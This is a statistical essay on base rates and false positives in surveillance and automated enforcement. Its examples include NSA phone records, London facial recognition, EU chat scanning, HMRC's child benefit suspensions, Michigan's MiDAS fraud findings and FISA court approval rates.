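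She would then look for more evidence. Suppose a second check confirms 80% of the terrorists it examines and 0.8% of the innocent people, a likelihood ratio of 100. If its errors are independent of those of the first check, 320 terrorists and 240 innocent people remain, and the probability rises from 1.3% to 57%. One of Schneier's readers sketched a similar process with invented numbers. About 30 analysts, each reading four or five files per working day, would spend a year cutting 30,000 flags to 3,000. A closer review would then leave 300 or 400 people for the police, 50 of them terrorists. Michael Tanji, a former intelligence officer, objected that the critics assumed "one and only one technique" was being used.

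Independence is a lot to ask of the second check. If the computer flags people who often phone a war zone and send money there, most of them will be migrants with families to support, and an analyst who finds the same habits suspicious will tend to confirm them. The result depends on how often she confirms an innocent person whom the computer has already flagged:

| Share of flagged innocent people whom the second check confirms | Terrorists left | Innocent people left | Probability that a person left is a terrorist |
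|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 320 | 240 | 57% |
| 8% | 320 | 2,400 | 12% |
| 80% | 320 | 24,000 | 1.3% |

In the last row, the second check removes a fifth of the offenders and a fifth of the innocent people, so those still flagged are no more likely to be offenders than before. To find out which row applies, an agency has to test the second check on people whom the first check has flagged, not on the general public.

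More stages also mean more misses. If one check catches 40% of terrorists and a second catches 80% of those, together they catch 32%, so 680 of Rudmin's 1,000 would get through. The reader's scheme would find 50 of the 1,000. This may still be worth having, but it would not fulfil a government's promise to find the terrorists.

### Thresholds and the cost of a mistake

Rudmin varied the detection rate and the false positive rate as though they were independent. Most systems of this kind produce a score, and the agency chooses the threshold above which someone is flagged. With a lower threshold, the agency flags more offenders but also more innocent people.

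To see how much this matters, suppose that the scores of terrorists and of innocent people each follow a bell curve of the same width, with the two curves just far enough apart to give Rudmin's 40% and 1 in 10,000 at one threshold. Other thresholds for the same system then give these results:

| Detection rate | Innocent people flagged | Probability that a flagged person is a terrorist |
|---|---|---|
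| 90% | 4.3 million | 0.02% |
| 40% | 30,000 | 1.3% |
| 10% | 310 | 24% |
| 1% | 1 | 91% |

So the same system could overwhelm its users with false alarms or produce a list of eleven people of whom ten are terrorists, depending on the threshold. Rudmin's most favourable case, with a 90% detection rate and only 3,000 false flags, isn't in the table because no threshold would produce it; that would require a better system. The bottom rows are less reliable because they depend on the far tails of the curves, where real scores rarely fit so neatly and an agency has almost no known cases to check them against.

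The best threshold depends on what happens to the people flagged. Another reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that a probability isn't enough to judge whether a programme is worthwhile without knowing how much harm each kind of mistake does. Acting on a flag is worthwhile if the odds of guilt are greater than the harm of acting against an innocent person divided by the benefit of acting against a guilty one. At odds of 1 to 75, the benefit has to be more than 75 times the harm.

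If acting means that an analyst spends an hour on each file, the whole list takes 30,400 hours, about 18 people's work for a year, or 76 hours for each terrorist on it. Most governments would accept that workload. If acting means arrest, the police would detain 75 innocent people for every terrorist. Rudmin was thinking of something like arrest, since he wrote of innocent people whom the state investigates, detains and interrogates. His commenters were mostly thinking of analysts reading files, and this difference explains much of their disagreement with him. The figures assume one list a year. A system that produced 30,000 new false flags every day would need thousands of analysts.

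Rudmin was right that a flag from a search of the whole population can't by itself justify doing anything serious to anyone. If 1 person in 300,000 is a terrorist, the evidence against a flagged person needs a combined likelihood ratio of about 300,000 to make guilt even as likely as not, however many techniques contribute to it. But he was wrong that this makes such a search useless or logically impossible. The calculation also leaves out that the agency collects the communications of 300 million people whether or not it flags them, which one can object to even if every flag is correct.

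### Telephone records, couriers and air passengers

The best documented American programme worked differently from the one Rudmin imagined. From 2006 until 2015 the NSA collected records of most domestic phone calls under a secret court's orders. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Analysts started from phone numbers they had reason to link to terrorism, rather than scoring the whole population. In 2012 there were fewer than 300 such numbers. Analysts looked at who had been in contact with each number, then at those people's contacts, and for a time went one step further. The people they examined therefore had a higher base rate of terrorists than the public, though a three-step search could include a great many strangers.

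In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, reported that it could not identify a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. The records led the government to one previously unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab but was not planning an attack. A review group appointed by President Obama had concluded a month before the board's report that the records were not essential to preventing attacks. Two of the board's five members opposed its recommendation to end the programme. One of them thought that counting the plots stopped was too narrow a test, because the records could also help investigators decide which leads to pursue.

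A smaller programme replaced it, in which the phone companies kept the records and the NSA asked for them. The board later found that the new programme cost about $100 million between 2015 and 2019 and only twice gave the FBI information it did not already have.

These findings describe a different failure from the one Rudmin predicted, which was that false alarms would far outnumber true ones. The NSA's warrantless wiretapping after 2001 offers some evidence for his prediction. Schneier cites a New York Times report that computers produced thousands of tips a month, all of them false alarms, though the newspaper's own wording, in January 2006, was "virtually all". The main complaint about the phone records is that investigators usually had the information already from other sources. A tip that repeats what the FBI already knows has a likelihood ratio near 1 given that knowledge, whatever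 the base rate and even if the tip is perfectly accurate.

SKYNET is closer to what Rudmin had in mind. The NSA project searched the phone records of some 55 million people in Pakistan for al-Qaeda's couriers. The Intercept made it public in 2015 by publishing slides that Edward Snowden had leaked. A program trained on the travel and calling habits of seven known couriers scored everyone else by resemblance. According to the slides, its best version had a false positive rate of 0.008% when set to catch half the couriers. Nine years before the slides were published, Rudmin had guessed a false positive rate of 0.01% and a detection rate of 40%.

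The likelihood ratio is 50% divided by 0.008%, or 6,250, and the false flags would number about 4,400. The share of flags that are right depends on how many couriers there were, which nobody outside al-Qaeda knew. With 1,000 couriers, about one flag in ten would be right, and with 100, about one in ninety. Both figures assume that the error rates are accurate. Patrick Ball, a statistician who works on human rights data, told Ars Technica in 2016 that the rates could not be trusted. Seven couriers are too few to train such a program, let alone test it.

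An Ars Technica headline suggested that the program might be killing thousands of innocent people. Martin Robbins replied in The Guardian that the slides didn't show drone operators choosing targets by score, and that they read like a report on research into finding couriers. The documents better support Robbins. But they also show that one of the top results was Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whom the slides labelled a member of al-Qaeda. He and Al Jazeera rejected this. A journalist who interviews militants travels and makes calls somewhat like a courier, so a second check based on his movements and contacts would have flagged him again.

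Under European Union law, airlines give national authorities their passengers' booking details, computers compare these with police databases and preset criteria, and a person must review each match before anyone acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union noted in a 2022 judgment that reviewers had rejected at least five out of every six people the computers identified in 2018 and 2019. At least 83% of the computers' flags were therefore wrong. This could mean that the system fails, as critics claim, but it could equally mean that the system works as its designers intended and that most errors mainly take up a reviewer's time. To judge which is right, one would need to know what happened to the people whose matches were approved, because a reviewer's approval doesn't show that a passenger was a criminal.

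### Faces in London

London's police publish better figures than any intelligence service. In live facial recognition, a camera compares passing faces with a watchlist and alerts officers when the similarity score is above a threshold. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 295 deployments between 6 January and 16 October 2026, with a watchlist that grew from about 17,000 people to 18,500. The list has a few errors and gives no totals, but its rows add up to 4,646,590 faces and 2,878 alerts. Officers confirmed 17 alerts as false and left another 49 as "true unconfirmed".

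Three quite different error rates come out of this one list:

| What someone might call the error rate | Figure |
|---|---|
| False alerts as a share of faces scanned | 0.0004% |
| False alerts as a share of alerts | 0.6% |
| Alerts that did not lead to an arrest, as a share of alerts | about 48% |

The first is practically the false positive rate, and the second is the share of alerts that are wrong. If all 49 unconfirmed alerts were mistakes too, the second would still be only 2.3%. The third measures something else, because an alert is true if the camera identifies the right person, but officers may then find nothing to arrest him for. The watchlist also isn't limited to people the police want to arrest.

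The Metropolitan Police prefer to give false alerts as a share of all faces scanned. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the force reported a rate of 0.0003% for the year to September 2025, with ten false alerts among more than three million faces. In *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners*, the privacy group Big Brother Watch used the same report to say that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Both statements can be true, but someone whom officers have just stopped can't work out from either one how likely it is that the alert was false.

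In earlier years, critics preferred to cite the share of alerts that were wrong. When the police scanned 8,600 faces at Oxford Circus in early 2020, the system produced eight alerts, one of them correct. The Verge's article, *London's Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people's faces without their consent last week*, put the false identification rate at 86%. Seven wrong alerts out of eight is actually 88%, and the same seven errors are 0.08% of the faces scanned.

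The pessimistic arithmetic did not hold in 2026, when more than 97% of the alerts identified the right person. The watchlist explains part of this. The cameras gave about 2,800 true alerts, so at least one face in every 1,650 or so belonged to someone on the list, about 180 times Rudmin's base rate for terrorists. With his false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the cameras would have given only about 465 false alerts, so most alerts would still have been right. The actual false positive rate was also about 27 times lower than his.

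But if the police had been looking for people as rare as Rudmin's terrorists, only about 15 of them would have walked past. With 17 false alerts, more than half the alerts would have been wrong even if the cameras had missed nobody. London's figures are therefore not evidence that cameras could pick out unknown terrorists. Facial recognition can't do that anyway, because it needs a photograph of each person the police are looking for. Schneier had listed a well-defined profile as one of the conditions for data mining to work, and a photograph of a face meets that condition about as well as any profile could.

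A trial at London railway stations shows what happens when there are few true alerts. Big Brother Watch (2026), in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*, reports that by June 2026 the British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones. The only alert was wrong, yet the false positive rate was much the same as on the streets, where it was 1 in 273,000. If true alerts had been as frequent as on the streets, there would have been about 200. We can't tell from the totals whether hardly anyone on the watchlist came by or the cameras missed those who did. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by the end the trial had cost £320,000 and covered more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests that came directly from the technology.

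The Metropolitan Police's list can't show the detection rate either, because nobody records the people on the watchlist who walked past without an alert. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the force's system at a threshold of 0.60. It found a detection rate of 89% and, with a watchlist of 10,000, a false positive rate of about 1 in 6,000. In the street deployments, which all used a threshold of 0.64, the false positive rate was roughly 45 times lower, even though the watchlist was longer and should have produced more errors. The software may have improved since the test, and street conditions differ from a test with volunteers, but part of the reduction probably came from a higher threshold that also misses more suspects.

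Base rates also matter in judging whether the errors are fair. The BBC reports that eight of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people, and that the force said the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether chance could explain it depends on the proportion of people scanned who were Black. If half were, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about one time in 18; if a quarter were, about one time in 2,400. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because a false alert happens when someone resembles a person on it. Ten cases are few, as the force said, but we can't check its claim about significance without knowing the proportion of Black people both among those scanned and on the watchlist.

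The Metropolitan Police has since won a court challenge to its use of the cameras. In the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, its commissioner cites more than 2,100 arrests so far, and 12 false alerts among more than three million faces the year before.

### Private messages in the European Union

European Union law allows messaging companies to search their users' messages for images of child sexual abuse. Opponents often make Rudmin's argument against this, and its strength depends on what the companies search for. Suppose a company scans a billion messages and one in a million contains abuse material, so there are 1,000 to find. A program that judges whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse, or whether an adult is grooming a child, might catch 90% and wrongly flag 1 message in 1,000. That gives 900 true flags and a million false ones. Companies can also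 compare images with digital fingerprints of material that investigators already know about. Recognising a particular image, like recognising a particular face, is much easier than recognising a kind of image. If this method wrongly flagged one message in a billion, there would be one false flag.

Official error rates that would settle the matter are scarce. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Patrick Breyer discusses the European Commission's 2025 evaluation. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, has campaigned against scanning for years and his summary is hostile, but he quotes the Commission as saying that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate. He adds that the Commission could not connect the scanning to convictions.

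In 2024 Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,700 reports from the American clearing house to which the large platforms send their findings, and judged about 48% of them not relevant under German criminal law. That is a lot of private material to reach the police for no reason, but the share is far below the 99.9% in the example above, probably because much of the detection relies on known images and some companies check flags before reporting them. The 48% is only a rough measure of machine error, because some reports come from users, some concern public posts rather than private messages, and some images that American law requires companies to report are legal in Germany.

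The legal position changed several times in 2026. The permission to scan began in 2021 as a temporary exception to the EU's privacy rules for electronic communications. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted against extending it by 311 to 228, with 92 abstentions (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*, 2026), and it lapsed after 3 April. Stephan Dreyer, a media law scholar in Hamburg, writes in *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control* (2026) that most providers kept scanning anyway, at considerable legal risk.

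The member states then sent the text back to Parliament for a second reading, in which a proposal passes unless at least 360 members, an absolute majority, vote to reject it. Members voted 314 to 276 for rejection, according to *The "Chat Control 1.0" saga* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposes the law. This fell short of 360, so the proposal survived. Governments confirmed it later in July, according to *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (Bertuzzi and Genovese, 2026). The law applies from 31 July 2026 to 3 April 2028. Companies may choose whether to scan, and end-to-end encrypted services such as Signal and WhatsApp are exempt.

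Some of the failed amendments would have dealt directly with the base-rate problem. One would have banned scanning for unknown images and another would have banned scanning for grooming, the two searches likely to produce the most false flags. They received 345 and 346 votes, also short of the 360 needed. A third, which received 322, would have limited scanning to specific suspects. If one in 1,000 of the suspects' messages contained abuse material, instead of one in a million, the program with 900 true flags per million false ones would have nearly half of its flags correct.

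Negotiations over a permanent law have continued since 2022, and Parliament is still asking for much the same limits. Tomas Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that Parliament's negotiators want searches only for known material, only against individual users and only with a judge's approval, while the Commission and the member states disagree. As of 26 November, the Irish presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, hoped to reach a deal on 8 December. Dreyer also prefers targeted searches. He says mass scanning finds a large number of abuse images, but he objects to searching everybody's messages to find them, and fewer false flags would not resolve that objection.

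## How should an agency decide whom to check?

Limiting a search to suspects, as the European Parliament wants, raises the base rate only if the suspects offend more than other people. An agency usually relies on its own past cases to judge who offends more, and those records include only the offences that somebody looked for.

### What enforcement records leave out

Suppose two districts have 10,000 benefit claimants each, and 2% commit fraud in both. The benefit office can check 1,000 claimants a year. It arbitrarily checks 600 in the first district and 400 in the second, choosing them at random, and finds 12 frauds in the first and 8 in the second. Someone who sees only these totals will think the first district has 50% more fraud. If the office divides next year's checks in proportion to the frauds it found, it will repeat the same split and get about the same results, which will seem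 to confirm the mistake. If it instead makes all its checks in the first district, the second will appear to have no fraud until someone checks there again.

The office could correct the mistake by dividing the number of frauds found by the number of checks made, which gives 2% in both districts. But this works only because staff chose claimants at random within each district. If they checked suspicious claims instead, the rate would also depend on how well they identified likely fraud.

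The records also depend on what the agency counts as an offence. GAO's *IRS Audit Selection Processes for Returns Claiming Refundable Credits* (2024), a review by the US Congress's auditors, examined postal audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. The IRS plans new audits partly from the results of old ones and aims for a low "no-change rate", the share of audits that leave a tax return as it was. But it also counts many audits in which the taxpayer never replied as changes. Between 2017 and 2022, roughly a quarter to a third of the audits from its main selection system ended that way each year. If 100 audits produce 50 proven errors, 20 correct returns and 30 cases with no reply, the no-change rate is 20%, but it is 29% among taxpayers who replied.

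A program trained on such results may learn to pick people who don't answer letters. IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply than others. A new scoring model had a lower no-change rate in its pilot, but a high share of the audits it picked ended without an adequate reply. IRS officials told GAO that past research had not suggested that many of the taxpayers who didn't reply were entitled to the credit they claimed, and that non-compliance was overstated to a similar degree for Black taxpayers and others. The IRS still agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, including one to also calculate the no-change rate without the cases in which taxpayers didn't reply.

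### What a random sample costs

A random sample avoids this circularity because past records don't affect who is in it. The IRS runs random audits for this purpose. The drawback is that most of the checks find nothing. In the invented benefit office, where 27% of flags were right, 1,000 checks on flagged claimants would find about 270 frauds. 1,000 random checks would find about 20 and trouble 980 honest people.

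The estimate from a sample is also rough. If 20 people in a sample of 1,000 are fraudulent, the true rate could plausibly be between 1.2% and 3.1%. With 200 in a sample of 10,000, the range narrows to about 1.7% to 2.3%. Sampling can't usefully estimate the rate of very rare offences. A sample of 10,000 people would almost certainly contain none of Rudmin's terrorists, and finding none would show only that the rate was probably below 3 in 10,000, 90 times the rate he assumed.

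For ordinary fraud, an agency can use a small share of its checks on a random sample and the rest on the claims that look worst. The sample shows what the targeted checks miss. It can't measure an offence that investigators don't recognise, however, and as in any other audit, it's hard to know what to conclude when claimants don't answer the letters.

### Press's square-root result

Even an agency that knows everyone's risk has to decide how to use that information. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (William Press, 2009) shows that, in one kind of search, checking people in proportion to their risk does no better than ignoring the risks.

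The search is for a single offender among N people. Person i is the offender with probability p, and at each check the searcher draws that person with probability q. The searcher keeps no record of whom he has checked, so he may draw the same person repeatedly. If person i is the offender, the search takes 1/q checks on average, just as it takes six throws on average to roll a six. Nobody knows who the offender is, so we average over everyone:

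expected number of checks = p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + p_N/q_N

If every q is 1/N, each term is N times p, and since the p's add up to 1, the total is N. If each q equals its p, each of the N terms is 1, so the total is again N.

The best choice lies between the two. Raising one person's q shortens the expected search at a rate of p/q². If that rate were higher for one person than for another, the searcher could shorten the search by moving some drawing probability from the second to the first. At the optimum the rate is therefore the same for everyone, so q is proportional to the square root of p. The expected number of checks is then the square of the sum of everyone's √p.

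In this example, one of 1,000 people is the offender. Ten of them each have a 5% chance of being that person, and the other 990 each have a chance of about 0.05%, so the ten together account for half the probability. The table also includes a search that Press used for comparison, in which someone lists everybody and checks each person once, starting with the riskiest.

| Method | Average checks if the offender is one of the ten | Average checks if he is one of the 990 | Overall average | Chance of finding him within 20 checks |
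|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform drawing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
| In proportion to p | 20 | 1,980 | 1,000 | 33% |
| In proportion to √p | 110 | 1,090 | 600 | 9% |
| From a list, riskiest first | 5.5 | 505.5 | 255.5 | 51% |

Drawing in proportion to p is quick when the offender is one of the ten, but otherwise the searcher keeps going back to the same ten innocent people. With the square-root rule, he checks each of the ten about ten times as often as anyone else, although each is 99 times as likely to be guilty. Uniform and proportional drawing take the same number of checks on average, even with only two suspects, when both take two. Scientific American's *Math against Profiling* wrongly attributed this result to the fact that non-terrorists vastly outnumber terrorists.

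Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, set out the assumptions behind the result and worked out what happens without some of them. The most important assumption is that the agency doesn't remember whom it has checked. An agency that can rank everyone by risk and keep track of its checks should start with the riskiest person and work down. In the example, this cuts the average from 600 checks to about 256. A tax office can do this, but staff at an airport checkpoint may not know whom their colleagues searched last week.

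Press also assumed that the search continues until it succeeds. Hoogstrate and Klaassen note that, when the number of checks is limited, several researchers think the average number of checks hardly makes sense as a target and the agency should minimise the chance that the offender escapes. As the last column of the table shows, with 20 checks, drawing in proportion to risk is 16 times as likely to succeed as drawing uniformly, and more than three times as likely as the square-root rule.

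If a check recognises an offender with probability s, the best q is proportional to the square root of p/s. People on whom a check works only a quarter of the time should therefore be checked twice as often as equally risky people on whom it always works. Someone who passes the checkpoint more often should face a lower chance of a check each time, because otherwise frequent flyers would be searched repeatedly just for flying.

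The result also assumes exactly one offender, whereas police and benefit offices look for many and can't check everyone. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* describes police officers who frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. If they had frisked only people with a high probability of carrying a weapon, they would have found almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks.

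Finally, all these methods need accurate probabilities for individuals, which are hard to get, as Scientific American's *Face Value* pointed out. Press thought the square-root rule was so hard to apply that it made more sense not to profile at all. That is reasonable advice for a checkpoint that keeps no records. It doesn't carry over to an office that keeps files, but if that office takes its probabilities from skewed enforcement records, the people it rates riskiest will be the ones it used to check most.

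### British child benefit and flight records

Agencies often choose whom to check by matching two sets of records. When many of the matches turn out to be wrong, the reason may be that the offence is rare, which is a base-rate problem. It may also be that the records are bad or that nobody looked at the case properly before acting, neither of which is a base-rate problem.

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the United Kingdom. It used flight records held by the Home Office, the interior ministry, to find people who had moved abroad and kept claiming. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives the counts.

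In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office the names of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. Flight records suggested that 4,262 of them had been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. HMRC dropped 79 after preliminary checks and investigated the other 4,183. It judged 2,245 ineligible. The other 1,938 were eligible or, according to payroll records, had a job in Britain. The base rate was therefore at least 1.1%. It could be higher, because HMRC investigated only the matches and would have missed anyone who left by ferry.

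The false positive rate was about 1%, since 1,938 of roughly 198,000 eligible people were matched by mistake. Measured against the 1.1% base rate, a match had a likelihood ratio of about 100, which is strong evidence. But eligible claimants outnumbered ineligible ones by nearly 90 to 1, so 46% of the matches were wrong. If 10% of claimants had been ineligible, an equally accurate match would have been wrong only about 8% of the time. This part of HMRC's difficulty came from the low base rate, which the pilot had measured before the full programme began.

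The random sample also suggested that HMRC had underestimated the problem. HMRC had previously put annual losses from claimants who had left at between £10 million and £30 million. If 1.1% of all families were ineligible for a full year, they would receive more than £100 million, even with only one child each. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because HMRC called its estimate conservative and some people will have been ineligible for only part of a year. But HMRC had been relying on limited data, such as cases where people had told another part of HMRC that they were leaving, which would probably miss most of those who told nobody.

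In the pilot, experienced staff looked for a current British job in the payroll records before contacting anyone, which removed 527 people. HMRC left out that step when it expanded the programme in August 2025. By October it had stopped payments to 23,794 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the country. By April 2026 it had found 9,010 of them (38%) ineligible. Another 14,156 (59%) were eligible or had been cleared by payroll records, and the remaining cases were undecided.

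When HMRC brought back a simpler payroll check at the end of October, the check cleared 5,327 people. More than a third of those wrongly suspended would therefore have kept their money if HMRC had checked the payroll first. HMRC stressed that its staff, not a computer, decided each suspension, but these were mostly temporary staff, and HMRC had thought the payroll check too complicated for them.

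The flight records were also flawed. They included people who had planned to fly but cancelled, and they did not show who came home by sea or rail. The expanded programme also went back five years instead of one, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only afterwards. HMRC even asked about children born after the supposed absence. The clearest case is Northern Ireland, where people could fly out and return through Dublin and across the land border. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee in September, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), reported that 744 of the 826 people suspended there (90%) were eligible, compared with about 60% elsewhere. The National Audit Office reports that once HMRC excluded those who had travelled to Ireland, non-compliance rates in Northern Ireland were comparable to those in other parts of the country, so the difference was not due to greater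 honesty there.

Even the final counts are uncertain, because HMRC treated people who never replied as having left. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that in January HMRC had found only 1,109 people non-compliant, just under 5% of those suspended, while another 5,600 had not answered and were deemed to be abroad. Marks's figures show what happened as HMRC closed such cases:

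| Month | Cases closed | Share of closed cases found ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,000 | 19% |
| November 2025 | 11,800 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 18,100 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 23,300 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 23,700 | 39% |

Failing to reply is some evidence that a person has left the UK, since somebody in Spain may never see a letter sent to Leeds. But a person who has moved house or is ill may not reply either, and several hundred people won their benefit back after February. The count of eligible people may also be too high, because HMRC began to accept confirmation by telephone without documents. HMRC said this was why the share of matches found ineligible fell from 54% in the pilot to 38%.

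HMRC's explanations for dropping the payroll check differed slightly. In *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, Dan Tomlinson (2026) said officials had removed it to "streamline the process", while HMRC told the National Audit Office that the main reason was a shortage of experienced staff. HMRC apologised in November 2025. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025) quotes HMRC's chief executive as defending the pilot but saying of the expansion, "I am sorry for this." By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. It estimates that the 23,794 enquiries saved £60 million.

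Since March 2026 HMRC has checked payroll records first and given people at least a month to reply before it stops their payments. This suits the evidence better, because a match that is about as likely to be right as wrong is a good reason to send a letter but a poor reason to cut off a family's income. By late July HMRC had closed about 650 of the nearly 4,100 new enquiries and found the claimant ineligible in almost half of those closed. That share could change a lot as the rest close, as it did in the earlier figures.

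### American voter rolls and citizenship records

US states have used SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security system for checking immigration status, to look for non-citizens on their voter rolls. In 2025 the department expanded it so that states could upload whole rolls and search by Social Security number. That October the Texas secretary of state announced that checking more than 18 million registered voters against SAVE had identified 2,724 "potential noncitizens", or 0.015%. The New York Times reported in January 2026 that about 49.5 million registrations nationwide had gone through SAVE and the department had referred about 10,000 of them, or 0.02%, for investigation.

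These rates are for suspected non-citizens. The true share of non-citizens could be lower, or higher if SAVE misses many. Officials in Travis County, which includes Austin, found that about a quarter of the 97 voters flagged there had already shown proof of citizenship when they registered. If the same were true across Texas, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about 680 citizens, or one in 26,000 voters. Few checks have such a low false positive rate, yet a quarter of the flags would still be wrong. The share of wrong flags could be even larger, because some flagged citizens may not have shown proof when they registered.

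Because the base rate is low, even a few mistakes make up much of the list. These mistakes fall mainly on naturalised citizens, because Social Security records may show a person's citizenship as it was years ago, and immigrants who become citizens don't always update them. The false positive rate for naturalised citizens must therefore be many times higher than for voters in general.

A further check was possible in Travis County's case because the state's driving licence files held the proof of citizenship. Texas asked its counties to investigate the names, and the counties gave voters 30 days to prove their citizenship before cancelling a registration. Voters who don't reply lose their registration, so, as with child benefit, the number of cancellations doesn't show how many people were non-citizens.

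### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. In many cases the system issued the finding of fraud itself. The agency later reviewed its decisions from those years and published the results in 2017:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings of fraud | Share that were wrong |
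|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings were wrong. The low rate of fraud among claimants can't explain most of these errors. Random audits for the US Department of Labor suggested that roughly 3% of unemployment benefit nationally went to fraud in those years. If 3% of Michigan's claimants were fraudulent and 15% of the computer's findings were right, a finding had a likelihood ratio of about 6. With a ratio of 100, as in HMRC's pilot, about three quarters of the findings would have been right at the same base rate.

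The evidence was weak largely because employers report wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in January, lost her job and claimed benefits from February. Spread over 13 weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so she seems to have worked while claiming. The system then sent claimants questions, often through online accounts they no longer used, and treated not answering within ten days as grounds for a finding of fraud. The penalty could be four times the benefit, on top of repaying it.

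The findings with human involvement were wrong about half as often, which suggests that human judgment helped, although those cases may have been different to begin with. Their error rate of 44% is still very high for accusations of fraud. An official who looks at the same averaged wages and unanswered questions has little chance of noticing that both are misleading.

The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015, and by August 2017 it had refunded about $21 million. It contested a class action until 2022, when Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that the claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. The state then agreed to pay $20 million.

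## What do an agency's figures show about how it decides?

We know the error rates for Michigan because the agency reviewed its own decisions. Outsiders usually have only routine totals, such as how many applications a court approved or how many police searches found something. Selection effects can distort these totals, because the process we want to judge has already filtered the cases we see.

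### A court that almost never refuses

The U.S. Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the government may wiretap or search suspected spies and terrorists, and it normally hears only the government's side. Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* reports that the judges refused eleven of 33,900 requests from 1979 to 2012. Critics often cite this 99.97% approval rate as proof that the court is a rubber stamp.

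Suppose government lawyers draft 1,000 applications, of which 300 are too weak to meet the legal standard. The lawyers know what the judges will accept, so they drop 290 of the weak ones and file the other 710. The court refuses 8 of the 10 weak applications it receives and approves the other 702 applications. Now suppose a lax court refuses only the most blatant cases, 11 of the 300 weak ones. The lawyers have no reason to hold anything back, so they file all 1,000. Both courts refuse about 1.1% of the applications filed.

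| | Careful court | Lax court |
|---|---|---|
| Applications filed | 710 | 1,000 |
| Weak applications filed | 10 | 300 |
| Weak applications refused | 8 | 11 |
| Weak applications approved | 2 | 289 |
| Approval rate | 98.9% | 98.9% |

The careful court stops most of the weak applications it sees and the lax court stops almost none, yet both approve 98.9% of applications. If an outsider sees only that approval rate, its likelihood ratio is about 1, so it should not change her opinion of the court.

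Clarke gives reasons to think that the real lawyers do filter their applications. An application takes time, and a lawyer who keeps losing in front of the same few judges damages his reputation. The government has also filed so many requests that it knows what the court will accept. In doubtful cases, a lawyer on the court's staff tells the government the judge's preliminary view before it files its final version. If the judges became stricter, the government would file better applications, and the approval rate might not change.

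Approval rates are similar in other one-sided procedures, such as requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps, where judges approved 99.93% of about 50,000 requests between 1968 and 2012. Clarke takes this as support for the selection argument, but concedes that those judges could be rubber stamps too. A comparison with less experienced applicants is a little more informative. Connecticut judges approved 90% of one-sided requests for restraining orders in domestic abuse cases, where most applicants presumably have little experience of what a judge will accept. If the selection argument is right, such applicants should have a lower approval rate, as they do here, but the two kinds of case differ in many other ways.

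### Changes, withdrawals and audits

Figures from an earlier stage of the process are better evidence. The government must show the court a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a hearing, and it may change or withdraw the proposal after hearing the court's concerns. In April 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice reported the figures for 2025 counted both ways. Of the final applications, 250 asked for electronic surveillance. The court approved all of them and modified eight, or 3%. The other count, which a 2015 law requires the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish, starts from 257 proposed applications:

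| What happened to the proposal | Number |
|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 157 |
| Modified | 82 |
| Refused in part | 15 |
| Refused | 3 |

So the court granted only 61% of the proposals as they stood. The two counts already differed in 2013. Lawfare lists 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance that year, of which the court refused none and modified 34, or 2%. But the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, reported that over three months of that year, 24.4% of matters involved substantive changes after the court intervened, not counting minor technical corrections.

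A court that rubber-stamped applications would be unlikely to change or refuse two in five. If an outsider began with even odds that the court was careful, and thought this rate ten times as likely from a careful court as from a rubber stamp, she would become 91% confident that it was careful. But that ratio is a guess, and the number of changes doesn't show how much they mattered. A judge could modify many applications by tightening the rules for storing recordings, yet approve every target.

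Swift (2026), in *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*, reports that a former chief judge said the FISA court frequently pushes back and makes agencies modify their requests. This agrees with the figures, but it is weaker evidence because a former chief judge would probably defend the court whether or not it was careful.

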